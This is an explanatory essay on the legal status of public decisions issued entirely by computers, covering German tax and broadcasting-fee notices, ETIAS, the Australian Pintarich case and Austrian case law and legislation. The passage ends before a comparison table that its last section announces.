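# Public Decisions Taken Entirely by Computers: Their Legal Assessment and the Human Role in the State

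## What is a public decision taken entirely by a computer?

A fully automated public decision is a ruling that a computer system issues in the name of a public authority without any official considering the individual case. In Germany, tax offices may assess income tax this way, and broadcasters may use the same method to demand overdue broadcasting fees from households. The resulting letter looks like other official letters and is equally binding.

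Administrative law developed around human officials who read the file, and its vocabulary reflects that. A *public decision* is a ruling by which a public authority settles a person's rights or duties in a particular case. An assessment that tells a baker to pay 2,300 euros in income tax for last year is a public decision, but the income tax statute is not, because it applies to everyone and doesn't settle any one person's bill. German lawyers call such a decision an administrative act (*Verwaltungsakt*). Otto Mayer, a founder of German administrative law, defined it in 1895 as an authoritative pronouncement of the administration that determines what the law is to be for the subject in the individual case. According to Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, many lawyers still think the current statute reflects that definition. The word "pronouncement"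 suggests a speaker, which makes the definition difficult to apply to computers.

A State can act only through *State organs*, meaning persons and bodies such as ministers, agencies and courts. When a registrar marries a couple, the State has married them. Each organ has its own *competence*, the legal power to take a particular kind of decision. A tax office, for example, cannot grant a building permit. *Attribution* is the legal step by which conduct counts as the conduct of an authority or a State. If a traffic warden writes a parking ticket, the city has fined the driver, and any challenge the driver brings is against the city.

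*Discretion* is the freedom the law leaves an authority to choose among several lawful outcomes. For example, a town may allow a café to put tables on the pavement, refuse, or allow them only until ten at night. By contrast, an official must grant child benefit to a parent who meets every condition. German law also recognises a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), the room to judge whether a condition is met, as when an examiner decides whether an essay deserves a pass. Germany's general rule on full automation excludes decisions that involve either discretion or a margin of appreciation.

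### One fee notice, handled three ways

The German broadcasting fee is a convenient example because its rule is short. The *Rundfunkbeitragsstaatsvertrag*, a treaty between the German states cited here in the edition by ARD, ZDF und Deutschlandradio, requires the holder of each dwelling to pay one fee. It presumes that any adult listed at the address in the residents' register is a holder. The fee has been 18.36 euros a month since August 2021, according to the *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of Beitragsservice, the joint office that keeps the accounts. When someone falls behind for the first time, the office sends a reminder, which is not a decision. If the person still does not pay, a fee notice follows. The notice is a public decision because it fixes the debt, adds a surcharge for late payment and makes enforcement possible.

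Suppose a woman moves into a flat in Nuremberg and doesn't pay the broadcasting fee for three months. In the oldest arrangement, an official decides alone. The official looks up her entry in the register, checks whether a flatmate already pays for the flat, checks her file for an exemption, multiplies the monthly fee of 18.36 euros by three, and signs a notice for 55.08 euros plus the surcharge.

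With decision support, a program finds an overdue account and drafts the notice, including the sum owed. A clerk checks the draft against the file and releases it, or holds it back because, for example, a letter from last week says that the account holder has gone abroad. The decision is legally the clerk's even if the clerk releases the notice unread. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a country chapter in a comparative study of automated decisions, describes the risk of automation bias, in which officials stop using their own judgement and accept whatever the algorithm recommends.

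Under full automation, the program matches the register against the accounts, waits for the deadline to pass, calculates the sum, produces the notice and sends it. The second arrangement had already automated the calculation, but full automation also removes the point at which a person could look at the account and hold the notice back. The German states expressly permitted full automation for fee notices from 1 June 2020, in a new § 10a of the treaty. The official reasons, given in Thüringer Landtag's *Thüringer Gesetz zu dem Dreiundzwanzigsten Rundfunkänderungsstaatsvertrag* (2020), are that such notices usually rest on simply structured facts and call for no discretion.

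A notice produced by a computer can also stop counting as fully automated if a person reviews it after it has been sent. In VGH München's *Keine Befreiung von der Rundfunkbeitragspflicht aus Gewissensgründen* (2021), a ruling of the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court, the claimant challenged two broadcasting fee notices from the summer of 2016. The claimant argued that they were void because a computer alone had produced them and no statute then allowed this. The court refused leave to appeal. It left open whether the law in 2016 allowed full automation, because the claimant had lodged an objection, a member of the broadcaster's staff had then reviewed both notices, and a signed decision had followed in June 2017. German procedure treats the first decision and the objection stage as one unit. In the court's view, the notices therefore did not count as fully automated, and the review had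 in any event cured the alleged defect. On this reasoning, if two people receive identical notices from the same program and only one objects, only the other ends up with a fully automated decision.

### What kind of program decides

Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021), in *Regulation and Policy*, describe an algorithm as a sequence of instructions that fixes every step and the order of the steps, so that whoever carries it out needs no fresh thought. The same input should always lead to the same outcome, although some algorithms contain an element of chance. A clerk with a fee table can execute an algorithm without a computer, and the sociologist Max Weber compared the predictability of a modern legal and administrative system to "the expected performance of a machine". Micklitz and colleagues consider tax and social security suited to algorithms because the rules in these fields often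 consist of calculations, aim to minimise discretion, and apply to data that the agency usually already has.

A few differences between kinds of software matter to a lawyer. In a *rule-based program*, people write out the conditions in advance. For example, if the register lists an adult at an address, no other account covers the dwelling and payment is overdue, the program issues a notice. Developers of a *learned model* choose a goal and examples, such as past tax returns marked as correct or false, instead of writing conditions. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. A *language model* is a learned model that produces text piece by piece, following patterns in very large bodies of writing.

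| | Who fixes the rule? | Can a lawyer trace the result? | Same input, same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | Lawmakers and officials set it; programmers write it out | Yes, condition by condition, if the authority keeps the code and the data | Yes, until someone changes the program |
| Learned model | People choose the data and the goal; training produces the rule | Only in part, because numerical weights stand in place of written conditions | Usually, until someone retrains it; a model that goes on learning in use can drift |
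| Language model | As for other learned models, with written instructions for the task on top | Poorly; the reasons it prints need not match how it arrived at the answer | Often not, because many systems choose among likely words partly at random |

German practice falls mostly in the first row. Ludwigs and Velling divide the digitalisation of administration into four stages, of which full automation is the third and self-learning algorithms the fourth. In 2023 they described the fourth stage as not yet realised and expected its results to be far harder to reconstruct afterwards. Three years later, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found that authorities' decision-making still relied primarily on deterministic algorithms, which do not develop further on their own, and that systems that only support officials were much more widespread than systems that decide. The sophistication of software therefore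 does not determine how much it decides. A simple program may issue fee notices without an official checking them, while an advanced model may only suggest which tax return an official should read first.

### How statutes draw the line

Since 1 January 2017, § 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities, under certain conditions, to issue an administrative act *vollständig durch automatische Einrichtungen* (entirely by automatic devices). Other German statutes similarly refer to administrative procedures carried out entirely by automatic devices. The tax code uses *ausschließlich automationsgestützt* (exclusively automated), and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat the two expressions as synonyms.

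Both contrast with an older phrase in the Act of 1976, which already contained special rules for decisions that an authority issues *mit Hilfe automatischer Einrichtungen*, with the help of automatic devices. The statute does not define such a device, but Ulrich Stelkens, in a chapter of the collection by Hill, Kugelmann and Martini (2018), *Digitalisierung in Recht, Politik und Verwaltung*, defines it as any technical installation that works without further human action according to parameters that someone set beforehand. A computer used as a better typewriter does not qualify, even if the clerk assembles the letter from stock paragraphs, and neither does a copying machine. The device has to take over at least part of reaching the decision, for instance by calculating a pension, and its work has to show in the operative part of the decision, which orders or grants something.

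In partial automation, as Ludwigs and Velling describe it, an official typically establishes the facts and the machine then applies the rule to them, so the machine may already draw the legal conclusion. Automation becomes full when the machine also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. The German category of partial automation is therefore a little wider than decision support in the ordinary sense, where the official has the last word on the result. In both, a person has dealt with the individual case.

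A decision can also count as taken entirely by a computer when people handle minor tasks, such as correcting an address or delivering the letter. The program may even pick out unusual cases and pass them to staff. A case leaves the category only if an official then finishes it. The tax code explicitly allows tax offices to proceed by automation alone as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can supply such a reason by entering information in a dedicated field of the tax return.

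European data protection law relies on a similar word. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids, with exceptions, certain decisions based *solely* on automated processing of personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union read this broadly in a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if it significantly determines a bank's refusal of credit, even if a bank employee formally refused. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the objection that this replaces a fairly objective test, whether a human intervened, with a question of degree that is hard to prove. The objection has force, but the objective test also has a weakness, since a clerk who releases every draft unread would satisfy it.

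Some scholars use a much wider term. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) covers all decisions that authorities make using algorithms and artificial intelligence, and includes Dutch litigation over software that only partly automated the grant of environmental permits. This breadth suits a comparison of procedural risks across countries, but is less useful for studying the legal consequences of having no official involved, because many of the decisions it covers still involve one.

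### A debate older than artificial intelligence

German lawyers began to debate these questions in the 1950s, when authorities first used mainframe computers for mass procedures. Article 12 of the Bremen constitution of 1947 had already declared that human beings stand above technology and machines. In *Über die Technisierung der Verwaltung* (1959), on the mechanisation of administration, Karl Zeidler doubted that a machine's output could be an official measure, since in his view such a measure requires a human act of will. Hans Peter Bull replied in *Verwaltung durch Maschinen* (1964), "administration by machines", that the output does rest on the authority's will, because its officials decided to hand the procedure over to the machine. Two years later the sociologist Niklas Luhmann examined law and automation from the perspective of administrative science in *Recht und Automation in der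 öffentlichen Verwaltung*. All three were writing about computers that calculated salaries, taxes and benefits by rules that people had written out, not about learned models.

Zeidler and Bull hardly contradict each other on the facts. Zeidler looked at the individual case and found no one deciding it, while Bull looked at the step before, where officials had chosen to let the machine decide cases of that kind. Evidence that no official decided a case is therefore not evidence that no human shaped its outcome. Whether a decision requires a human will is a separate legal question that is still disputed.

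The people whose choices shape a fee notice can be far removed from the individual case. In 2025 the Beitragsservice automatically opened about 0.94 million fee accounts based on register data. In about 0.59 million cases, the resident had not replied to its letters or had sent nothing usable. In the other 0.35 million, the resident had given a starting date that differed from the register's, and the office used the register's date. Somebody had decided that the register should take precedence over the resident's word for this purpose. The office's administrative board also suspended the dispatch of fee notices for a time because it expected the Federal Constitutional Court to rule soon on the level of the fee. Dispatch resumed in May. The heads of government of sixteen states had signed the clause that lets a program issue the notices. None of these people would have looked at the account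 of the woman in Nuremberg, but whether a notice reached her, when, and for how many months depended on their choices.

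## Which decisions do States leave to computers, and how are they produced?

A program can produce a broadcasting fee notice with little more than a register entry, a deadline and a multiplication. An income tax assessment is harder to automate fully because it has to take in wages, insurance contributions, commuting costs and many possible deductions. In Germany, officials still deal with most returns, but about one in six now results in a notice without anyone at the tax office having considered it.

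### From tax return to tax notice

A nurse in Freiburg who files her income tax return for 2025 probably does so through ELSTER, the tax administration's online system. The share of income tax returns filed this way rose from 76.6% in 2022 to 81.1% in 2024, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question. Since 1 July 2026, an app has offered registered users a preview of their tax notice and a pre-filled return that they can submit with one click. Berlin's finance department, the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, describes the app in *Es geht los* (2026), a reply to a member of the city's parliament.

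The tax administration can fill in the return because it already holds many of the figures. Employers report wages to it, and health insurers and pension funds report contributions and payments. Under § 150(7) of the tax code, these figures count as the nurse's own statements unless she enters different ones in a free-text field. The program combines the reported figures with information only she can supply, such as the number of days she drove to the hospital.

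The return then goes through a risk filter (*Risikomanagementsystem*), which compares it with confidential criteria and picks out unusual cases for staff to check. The administration keeps the criteria secret because a taxpayer who knew that the filter ignored claims below a certain amount could claim just under it. The tax code also lets the administration consider the cost of checking, so the filter will let some small errors through.

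Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer list three routes by which a file reaches an official:

- The filter flags it, perhaps because the nurse claims an unusually large sum for a home office.
- A random check selects it, even if nothing about it looks odd.
- The nurse asks for a person herself, by writing in the dedicated field that, say, her employer reported the wrong wage.

If none of these happens, the program calculates the tax, deducts what the employer has already withheld, and issues the notice. The same provision of the tax code also allows a program to correct or cancel an assessment later. From 1 January 2027 the notice will generally arrive digitally instead of by post, according to *Digitaler Steuerbescheid ab 2027*, a press release from VLH, an association that helps employees with their tax returns.

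An official doesn't necessarily check the whole of a flagged return. The Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*, an annual report on the tax offices of Thuringia, explains that the filter also limits staff to checking particular points. An official might ask the nurse for the receipt for a desk, accept it and release the file. That assessment is not fully automated, although the program handled everything except the desk. The official statistics on full automation therefore understate how much of the work programs do.

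### Why the random checks matter

A filter can flag only what its criteria cover. If a new kind of false claim meets none of them, every return that contains it will pass. Staff can find this gap only by examining returns that the filter would have let through. Random checks therefore serve mainly to test the filter, and they work only if staff examine the selected returns properly.

The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, a chapter of the state audit office's annual report for 2020, records sometimes serious mistakes by staff handling income tax assessments, which led to 175,000 euros in lost tax. Staff had no concrete instructions on how much to check or how closely. The federal and state working groups that regularly review the risk-management filter relied mostly on randomly selected cases. The auditors concluded that decisions about the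 filter for the whole country might therefore rest on unreliable data.

The sum is small, but a missed error can lead to more. If a clerk overlooks a false claim in a randomly selected return, the return will count as sound in the review, and the filter may go on passing similar claims in returns that nobody reads. A figure for lost tax also includes only mistakes in the taxpayer's favour, so it leaves out the nurse who forgot a deduction that an attentive official might have pointed out to her.

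Bavaria's audit office (ORH) was harsher. Its *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up to its 2022 annual report, repeats the finding that the filter still had defects more than ten years after its introduction. The auditors asked for better underlying data and higher priority for the IT projects that test the filter. They considered the flaws in the filter's risk-class model serious enough for the administration to reconsider using the model at all.

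### How many returns no official considers

The most recent national figure is 16.7%, for 2024. Figures for 2025 exist for individual states.

| Share of income tax cases assessed without an official | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, all states together | 12.9% | 14.3% | 16.7% | – |
| Baden-Württemberg | 12.61% | 12.88% | 15.93% | 18% |
| Thuringia, employees | – | – | – | about 38% |
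| Thuringia, other individual taxpayers | – | – | – | 12% |

The figures for Baden-Württemberg up to 2024 come from the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). It also gives a total of about 4.69 million income tax cases for 2024, so the share for that year equals roughly 750,000 assessments, compared with about 520,000 in 2022.

In Thuringia, whether a machine alone assesses a tax return depends greatly on the kind of taxpayer. Tax offices there assessed 202,156 employees entirely by machine in 2025, but only 31,230 people in the group that includes traders, freelancers, farmers and landlords. An employee's return consists largely of figures that somebody else has already reported, whereas a shopkeeper's does not, so the tax office has less to compare it with.

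The *Bearbeitungscheck 2024*, a survey by the taxpayers' association Bund der Steuerzahler, gives higher shares of 20.5% for 2023 and almost 22% for 2024. The association counts returns for a single tax year, while the government reports a share for each calendar year. That may explain part of the gap, as would an average that weighted small and large states equally, but the cause is not established. The government's figure is safer to use because it is the combined result for all the states.

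More automation has not consistently led to faster tax notices. In Baden-Württemberg, the average processing time fell from 63 days in 2023 to 50 in 2024, while the automated share rose by three percentage points. In Thuringia, the average wait for employees rose by almost six days in 2025, to 41.4 days, even though computers processed more than a third of their returns without an official. The Thüringer Finanzministerium attributes delays to changed filing deadlines, which made returns pile up at certain times.

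The tax offices have not lost many staff either. They had the equivalent of 97,603 full-time staff in 2022 and 96,901 in 2024, when almost 6,900 posts were vacant. The number of IT staff in the states' tax administrations grew by about 40%, from 3,400 in 2015 to 4,785 in 2024. The German federal government doesn't link either trend to automatic assessment, and vacancies alone would give the offices a reason to automate.

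### Why full automation is rare outside taxation

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write in their 2026 survey that fully automated systems have "barely been used" in German administrative practice. Taxation is an exception, and they describe the tax authority as a pioneer. Their other practical examples are the broadcasting fee notice and vehicle registration. Statutes on electrical equipment, batteries and the travel expenses of federal staff also permit full automation, but we can't infer from this how often authorities use it.

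The count also depends on what one includes. German lawyers treat a traffic light as a general administrative decree (*Allgemeinverfügung*), a form of administrative act addressed to a group, here everyone approaching the junction. They classify motorway speed limits that algorithms adjust in real time the same way. On that view, a red light may well be the most common fully automated public decision. Traffic lights show that the law has long accepted binding commands from a device, though they are poor evidence that computers are taking over the work of officials.

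Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer blame Germany's slow progress mainly on practical implementation and less on missing technology. The federal administration and the sixteen states can each choose their own strategy for digital communication. Authorities met massive public criticism when they tried online-only procedures during the pandemic and again during the property tax reform. Germany has only sporadically tested the "once-only" principle, under which authorities share information so that citizens need not supply it repeatedly. One test, in Bremen, linked birth certificates with child and parental benefits.

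The last of these obstacles probably explains much of the tax offices' lead. A program cannot verify a fact if the body that holds the information does not send it. Employers have to send wage data to the tax administration, so an employee's assessment can start from figures the administration already has. A benefits office that still has to ask applicants for paper certificates needs to improve its supply of data before its software.

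### ETIAS: a computer may approve but not refuse

The European Union plans to approve most applications automatically in its travel authorisation system, ETIAS. Travellers who do not need a visa, such as British and American tourists, will have to obtain a permit before their trip. A 2018 regulation created the system and sets out the procedure.

The traveller completes an online form and pays a fee, now 20 euros. The system compares the answers with European and Interpol databases, which include records of stolen passports and of people a State has banned from entry. It also checks them against a watchlist and a set of screening rules, which are based on statistics and other information and identify combinations of characteristics that suggest a higher risk. A match is called a *hit*, and if there is none, the system issues the permit automatically.

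If there is a hit, staff of a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, check whether it concerns the applicant, since two people may, for example, share a name and date of birth. If the hit is false and there is no other obstacle to approval, the system issues the permit. If the hit is genuine or doubt remains, the file goes to officials in a member state, who decide. They must assess each case individually and may not refuse a permit automatically because a screening rule produced a hit.

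ETIAS is not yet in operation. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the launch had been postponed indefinitely. In mid-October the application portal was still closed, and Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, attributed the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings. A few days later Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, called a 2026 start unlikely. By then Frontex and the travel agents' association ECTAA had found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers. Because ETIAS has not started, it shows what European legislators are willing to automate but not how well the arrangement works.

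A hypothetical example shows the difference between automating approvals and automating refusals. Suppose 1,000 harmless travellers apply under each system, and the same software wrongly stops 50 of them. If a person reviews each hit, those 50 wait longer, but most should still get their permits. If each hit leads directly to a refusal, they lose their trips unless they appeal.

Missing data can also help one applicant and harm another. Under ETIAS, having no entry in a database of stolen passports counts in the applicant's favour. But if a benefit requires ten years of residence and a town has lost its records for two of them, the outcome depends on what the program is allowed to decide. A program that can only approve will pass the file to an official, who can ask for old rent receipts. A program that can also refuse may treat the missing records as proof that the applicant lived elsewhere.

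Automatic approval has its own drawbacks. Travellers who are wrongly approved, unlike those wrongly refused, have no reason to complain, so the authority may never learn of the mistake unless it checks a sample, as the German tax offices do. Approval may also harm someone other than the applicant, as when a building permit allows construction that blocks a neighbour's light. Some German scholars therefore exclude decisions in which third parties must take part from full automation, whether the result is approval or refusal.

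States also automate unfavourable decisions, such as the German broadcasting fee notice. A tax assessment is harder to classify as favourable or unfavourable, because it may accept every figure in the nurse's return and still leave the nurse with tax to pay.

### Benefits, taxes and fines in other countries

Sweden automates many decisions on parental benefit, the annual income tax of private individuals and permits for learner drivers. The Swedish National Audit Office examined all three in 2020. It found automation efficient but criticised weak control and follow-up, much as the German auditors had criticised the tax filter.

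Finland's tax administration had been making automated assessments for years when a deputy parliamentary ombudsman objected in 2019 that they lacked a proper legal basis. General legislation on automated decisions followed in 2023. In Denmark, the tax authority prepares most employees' annual assessments from data that employers and banks report. Hungarian law also provides for automatic decisions, including traffic fines based on camera recordings.

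Since 2019, Estonia's Social Insurance Board has automated the step before the decision, using register data to identify families entitled to certain benefits and offer them the money before they apply. This can help parents who would never have found the form. But a family will not receive an offer if its child is missing from the register, so the system still needs an ordinary way to apply.

Australia's care assessments are harder to classify. They calculate how much help a person needs, unlike the earlier Robodebt scheme, which automated demands for the repayment of benefits. In aged care, an assessor talks to an older person and enters the answers in a standard assessment tool. A program then turns the answers into a classification, which determines the level of funding. Assessors reportedly cannot change that result, even if they believe it is wrong. The National Disability Insurance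 Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, has planned to calculate individual budgets in a similar way, and its staff reportedly would also be unable to change the computed figure.

An assessor who has visited the applicant at home has considered the individual case, so these are not fully automated decisions in the strict sense. They are not decision support either, because the program draws the conclusion from the assessor's answers. In Thuringia, an official may look at a single receipt and still change the tax bill, whereas the Australian assessor may know far more about the person but, if the reports are right, cannot change the result. Whether a human took part in a case is therefore a poor guide to whether a human could have affected its outcome.

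### Where learned models come in

Public discussion often describes all such automation as artificial intelligence. In December 2025 opposition members of Baden-Württemberg's state parliament asked about a remark by the finance minister, Danyal Bayaz. By their account, he had told an audience that AI systems already processed 18% of income tax returns. In its reply, signed by Bayaz and included in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), the ministry said that the 18% were cases in which the risk filter had found no reason to involve an official, and that the automatic processing used no AI. Tax offices in the state did use AI to search for information and to summarise or translate publicly available material, but not to take decisions with legal effect on taxpayers.

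Academic writing can also blur the line between artificial intelligence and deterministic algorithms. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that authorities use artificial intelligence mainly for large numbers of similar decisions, and their examples include tax, pensions and fines. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that deterministic algorithms still predominate. The ministry's reply is more specific evidence on taxation in Baden-Württemberg, and it supports that finding.

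German authorities do use more advanced software, but mostly at a stage before the decision. Since 2017 the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has analysed language samples to help establish where refugees come from, but an official decides the asylum claim. Police in some states use software to predict where crime is likely, and Hesse has passed a law that lets its police search their data with a platform from the American company Palantir. These tools can have serious consequences for people even though they do not issue decisions. For example, if the software assigns an asylum seeker's accent to the wrong country, the official may doubt the applicant's story from the start.

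Language models have so far taken on office work. In Baden-Württemberg, F13, an assistant developed by the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, helps public servants search documents and draft texts. Other authorities use chatbots to answer standard questions or help people fill in forms. Albania went further in name, giving an AI system the title of minister in 2025. In the German examples, neither language models nor the agents built on them issue binding notices.

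## Is it a decision if no human mind reached it?

If a public decision requires someone to have made up their mind, a tax bill or fine that no official considered is not a decision, even though most people who receive one assume that it binds them. The recipient of such a fine would owe nothing, and an authority could ignore its own written promise if no official had considered it. An Austrian tax tribunal accepted this argument in 2005 and freed a business from a surcharge. An Australian court accepted a version of it in 2018 and ruled against a taxpayer.

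### A letter that nobody read

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian with a property business, had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office put his debt at A$1,156,787.72, about A$821,000 of it tax and A$335,000 interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who discussed it with both men by phone.

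In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing to take to his bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich was to pay the tax in full while the tax office considered the interest.

Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. On 8 December the system sent Pintarich a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Celantano had not read the letter before it went out and could not later explain how the sentence about interest got into it. Pintarich showed the letter to the bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date.

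In February Celantano told the accountant that the office was still reviewing the interest. In May 2015 the office refused most of the request and demanded a further A$344,604.90. In August it explained that it had issued the December letter in error. After another application, it waived part of the interest in May 2016. Pintarich challenged that decision in court, arguing that the December letter had already waived the interest, so the office had nothing left to decide.

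### Two requirements and a dissent

The judge who first heard the case thought Pintarich was straining the meaning of the letter. On appeal, all three judges agreed with Pintarich that its natural meaning was a full settlement of tax and interest, but he still lost by two votes to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. Nobody else had considered the request.

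The majority took these two requirements from a 1999 case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to the registry, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. The court had to decide whether they came too late. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so only the outward act was in dispute, and the case offers little support for a strict mental requirement. The majority acknowledged this difference. They also accepted that the two requirements might not suit every dispute. In an earlier case, two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day, and a court had found that granting one permit amounted to refusing the other, although nobody had specifically considered the refusal.

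Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought that the idea of a decision as the product of human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Under this test, a tax demand from a dog catcher would bind nobody, but Celantano had the necessary authority and was doing his ordinary job. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs unread. He added that a court order is a decision even if it fails to express what the judge meant.

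The tax office had a reasonable point about reliance. From 11 December onwards, it sent Pintarich account statements showing a growing balance, and he received several before he paid. The statements may have weakened his claim to have trusted the letter, but they don't show whether the letter was a decision when the office sent it.

The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and might leave people unable to rely on official letters. They expected such cases to be rare, and noted that anyone claiming that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion would usually need evidence. But the authority holds that evidence, and Pintarich could not know what Celantano had been thinking. The tax office won largely because its own officer testified that he had not decided anything. On this reasoning, an office may be bound if its official considers a request badly, but can disown the letter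 if the official never considers the request at all. Kerr also worried about the bank, which had relied on the letter when it lent money.

Pintarich tried to argue on appeal that the letter had created a contract, or at least that the office could not go back on its word after he had relied on it. The Federal Court of Australia refused to hear these arguments because he had not raised them at first instance. The ruling leaves open whether somebody in his position could win on either ground.

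Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, reports that in October 2018 Australia's highest court refused the taxpayer permission to appeal because he had too little prospect of success. A journal article on the affair, *‘It is a bad look’*, takes its title from a senior tax officer's description of the refusal to waive the interest.

The ruling depended on what Celantano had concluded, and the same reasoning would cover a typist's mistake. Stacks Law Firm therefore overstates the computer's importance when it warns readers that computer-generated letters could be unreliable because machines cannot make rational decisions. The case also did not involve a fully automated decision, since an official handled the request and started the process that produced the letter. The ruling matters for full automation because a notice that no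 official has considered would always fail the majority's first requirement, unless a statute provided otherwise.

### Can a machine declare an intention?

The same problem arises in the German definition of an administrative act. On a traditional view, such an act contains a declaration of intent, in which the authority expresses its will to bring about a legal effect. A computer has no will, so on this view its output cannot be an administrative act. Zeidler's doubts in 1959 rested on much the same idea. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report two counterexamples from the German literature: silent approval and traffic lights.

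Under § 42a of the Administrative Procedure Act, a statute can provide that an application counts as approved if the authority lets a deadline pass. If a shopkeeper applies for a permit under such a statute and the deadline passes before any official opens her file, she has her permit. German law therefore recognises approvals that nobody intended. But silent approval takes effect because a statute provides for it, so it shows that a legislature can dispense with intention, not that a court may do so on its own.

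Traffic lights are a harder case for the traditional view, because a red light counts as an administrative act although no official decides to stop any particular car. Defenders of that view could correctly reply that officials chose the junction and approved the timings, but they would then be accepting that an intention formed in advance is enough. Bull had argued much the same in 1964. Similarly, someone who sets up a standing order for the rent intends each month's payment without thinking about it again.

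The German legislature has since settled most of the question by expressly recognising fully automated administrative acts in § 35a. Scholars tend to think that an automated notice issued without the legal basis § 35a requires is unlawful but not void, and so still exists in law as an administrative act. The older dispute remains important in countries without such a statute, and for programs that produce something their users never foresaw.

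### Austria looks for a will behind the computer

Austrian courts have applied the idea of an authority's will to actual notices. In the 1980s a man paid two traffic fines of 400 schillings each, then sued to get his money back because no official had signed them. The Verfassungsgerichtshof (1988), Austria's Constitutional Court, dismissed his claim. It held that a computer-issued fine is valid without a signature, provided that it is attributable to an authority.

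The court had explained this condition in December 1987. The authority named in the notice must actually have caused it and be able to exercise a *determining influence* on the automated process. In a 1980 ruling, the court had also required every individual notice to be traceable to the will of the body that the law appoints to decide. These requirements can lead to different results when a program runs by itself, since an office may be able to stop any notice without having willed a particular one.

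The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, gave practical reasons in 1988 for requiring a person to approve decisions. If nobody had to, superiors could not effectively give instructions, and a public body that had paid compensation for a wrong decision could not recover the money from the official responsible. These are reasons to make someone answerable, but they don't obviously require that person to think about every case. Making a named official answerable for the program might be enough.

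This tension became a practical problem in a dispute over a surcharge for late payment. After an audit, a partnership in Upper Austria owed about 46,000 euros in additional turnover tax for 2001 and 2002. A program at the federal computing centre issued a surcharge notice in the name of the local tax office. The partnership appealed to the Unabhängiger Finanzsenat, an independent tax tribunal, which asked the office whether anyone there had approved the notice. The office replied that nobody had, although its staff could have stopped the notice.

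In January 2005 the tribunal held that the surcharge notice was not a decision and rejected the appeal as inadmissible, because there was nothing to appeal against. The partnership had formally lost, but the notice had no legal effect.

The tribunal also considered a version of Bull's argument, that there was a human will behind the notice because people at the finance ministry had commissioned the program. But the ministry and the local tax office have separate legal powers, and in the tribunal's view the ministry's will could not replace the office's. The tribunal added that staff who merely fail to stop a program have not started it. It feared that otherwise anyone good with a word processor could produce a valid tax notice.

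This view lasted until December 2006, when the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled a ruling by the tribunal's Linz branch at the request of a tax office, as a later decision of the Unabhängiger Finanzsenat records. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2006) agreed that a tax decision requires an official's approval, but found that the tax code conclusively presumed this approval for automated notices. It also stated more broadly that a wholly automated decision is permissible if the competent authority, or a contractor working for it, enters the relevant data and controls the program that applies the law to them.

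The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2011) later read this ruling narrowly. In its view, an official's general influence on the process was enough only for charges such as late-payment surcharges, which leave hardly any room for choice. For other tax notices, the court required an official to have caused the individual notice.

Outside tax law, Austria's general procedure act required a person to approve every decision. The government's notes to a 2026 bill (Bundesregierung, *Erläuterungen*) acknowledge that full automation is incompatible with this requirement of an official act of will in each case. The bill therefore added § 18a as a legal basis for fully automated decisions. The upper house approved the bill on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). § 18a covers artificial intelligence as well as rule-based programs, according to Cornelißen's *Österreich erlaubt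 Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026).

The bill also adopted the Constitutional Court's phrase "determining influence". *AVG-Novelle*, a critique by the digital rights organisation epicenter.works, objects that the bill's requirements for an authority (traceability, a test phase, a way to intervene and continuing checks) are standard precautions for any official IT system and do not establish whether the authority determines the result. The court developed the phrase for rule-based systems, where officials can settle in advance what follows from each set of facts, whereas an authority can test a language model on thousands of letters and still not know how it will word the next one.

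### Three tests, applied to three letters

The Australian majority and the Linz tribunal asked whether a human mind had considered the individual case. Bull, and the Austrian court in 2006, accepted the human thought behind the program as enough. Kerr asked how other people would understand what the authority had done, in effect an objective test from the addressee's point of view. The table applies each test to a speeding fine, a refused grant and a letter about tax interest, assuming that no official considered the matter and no statute settles the question.

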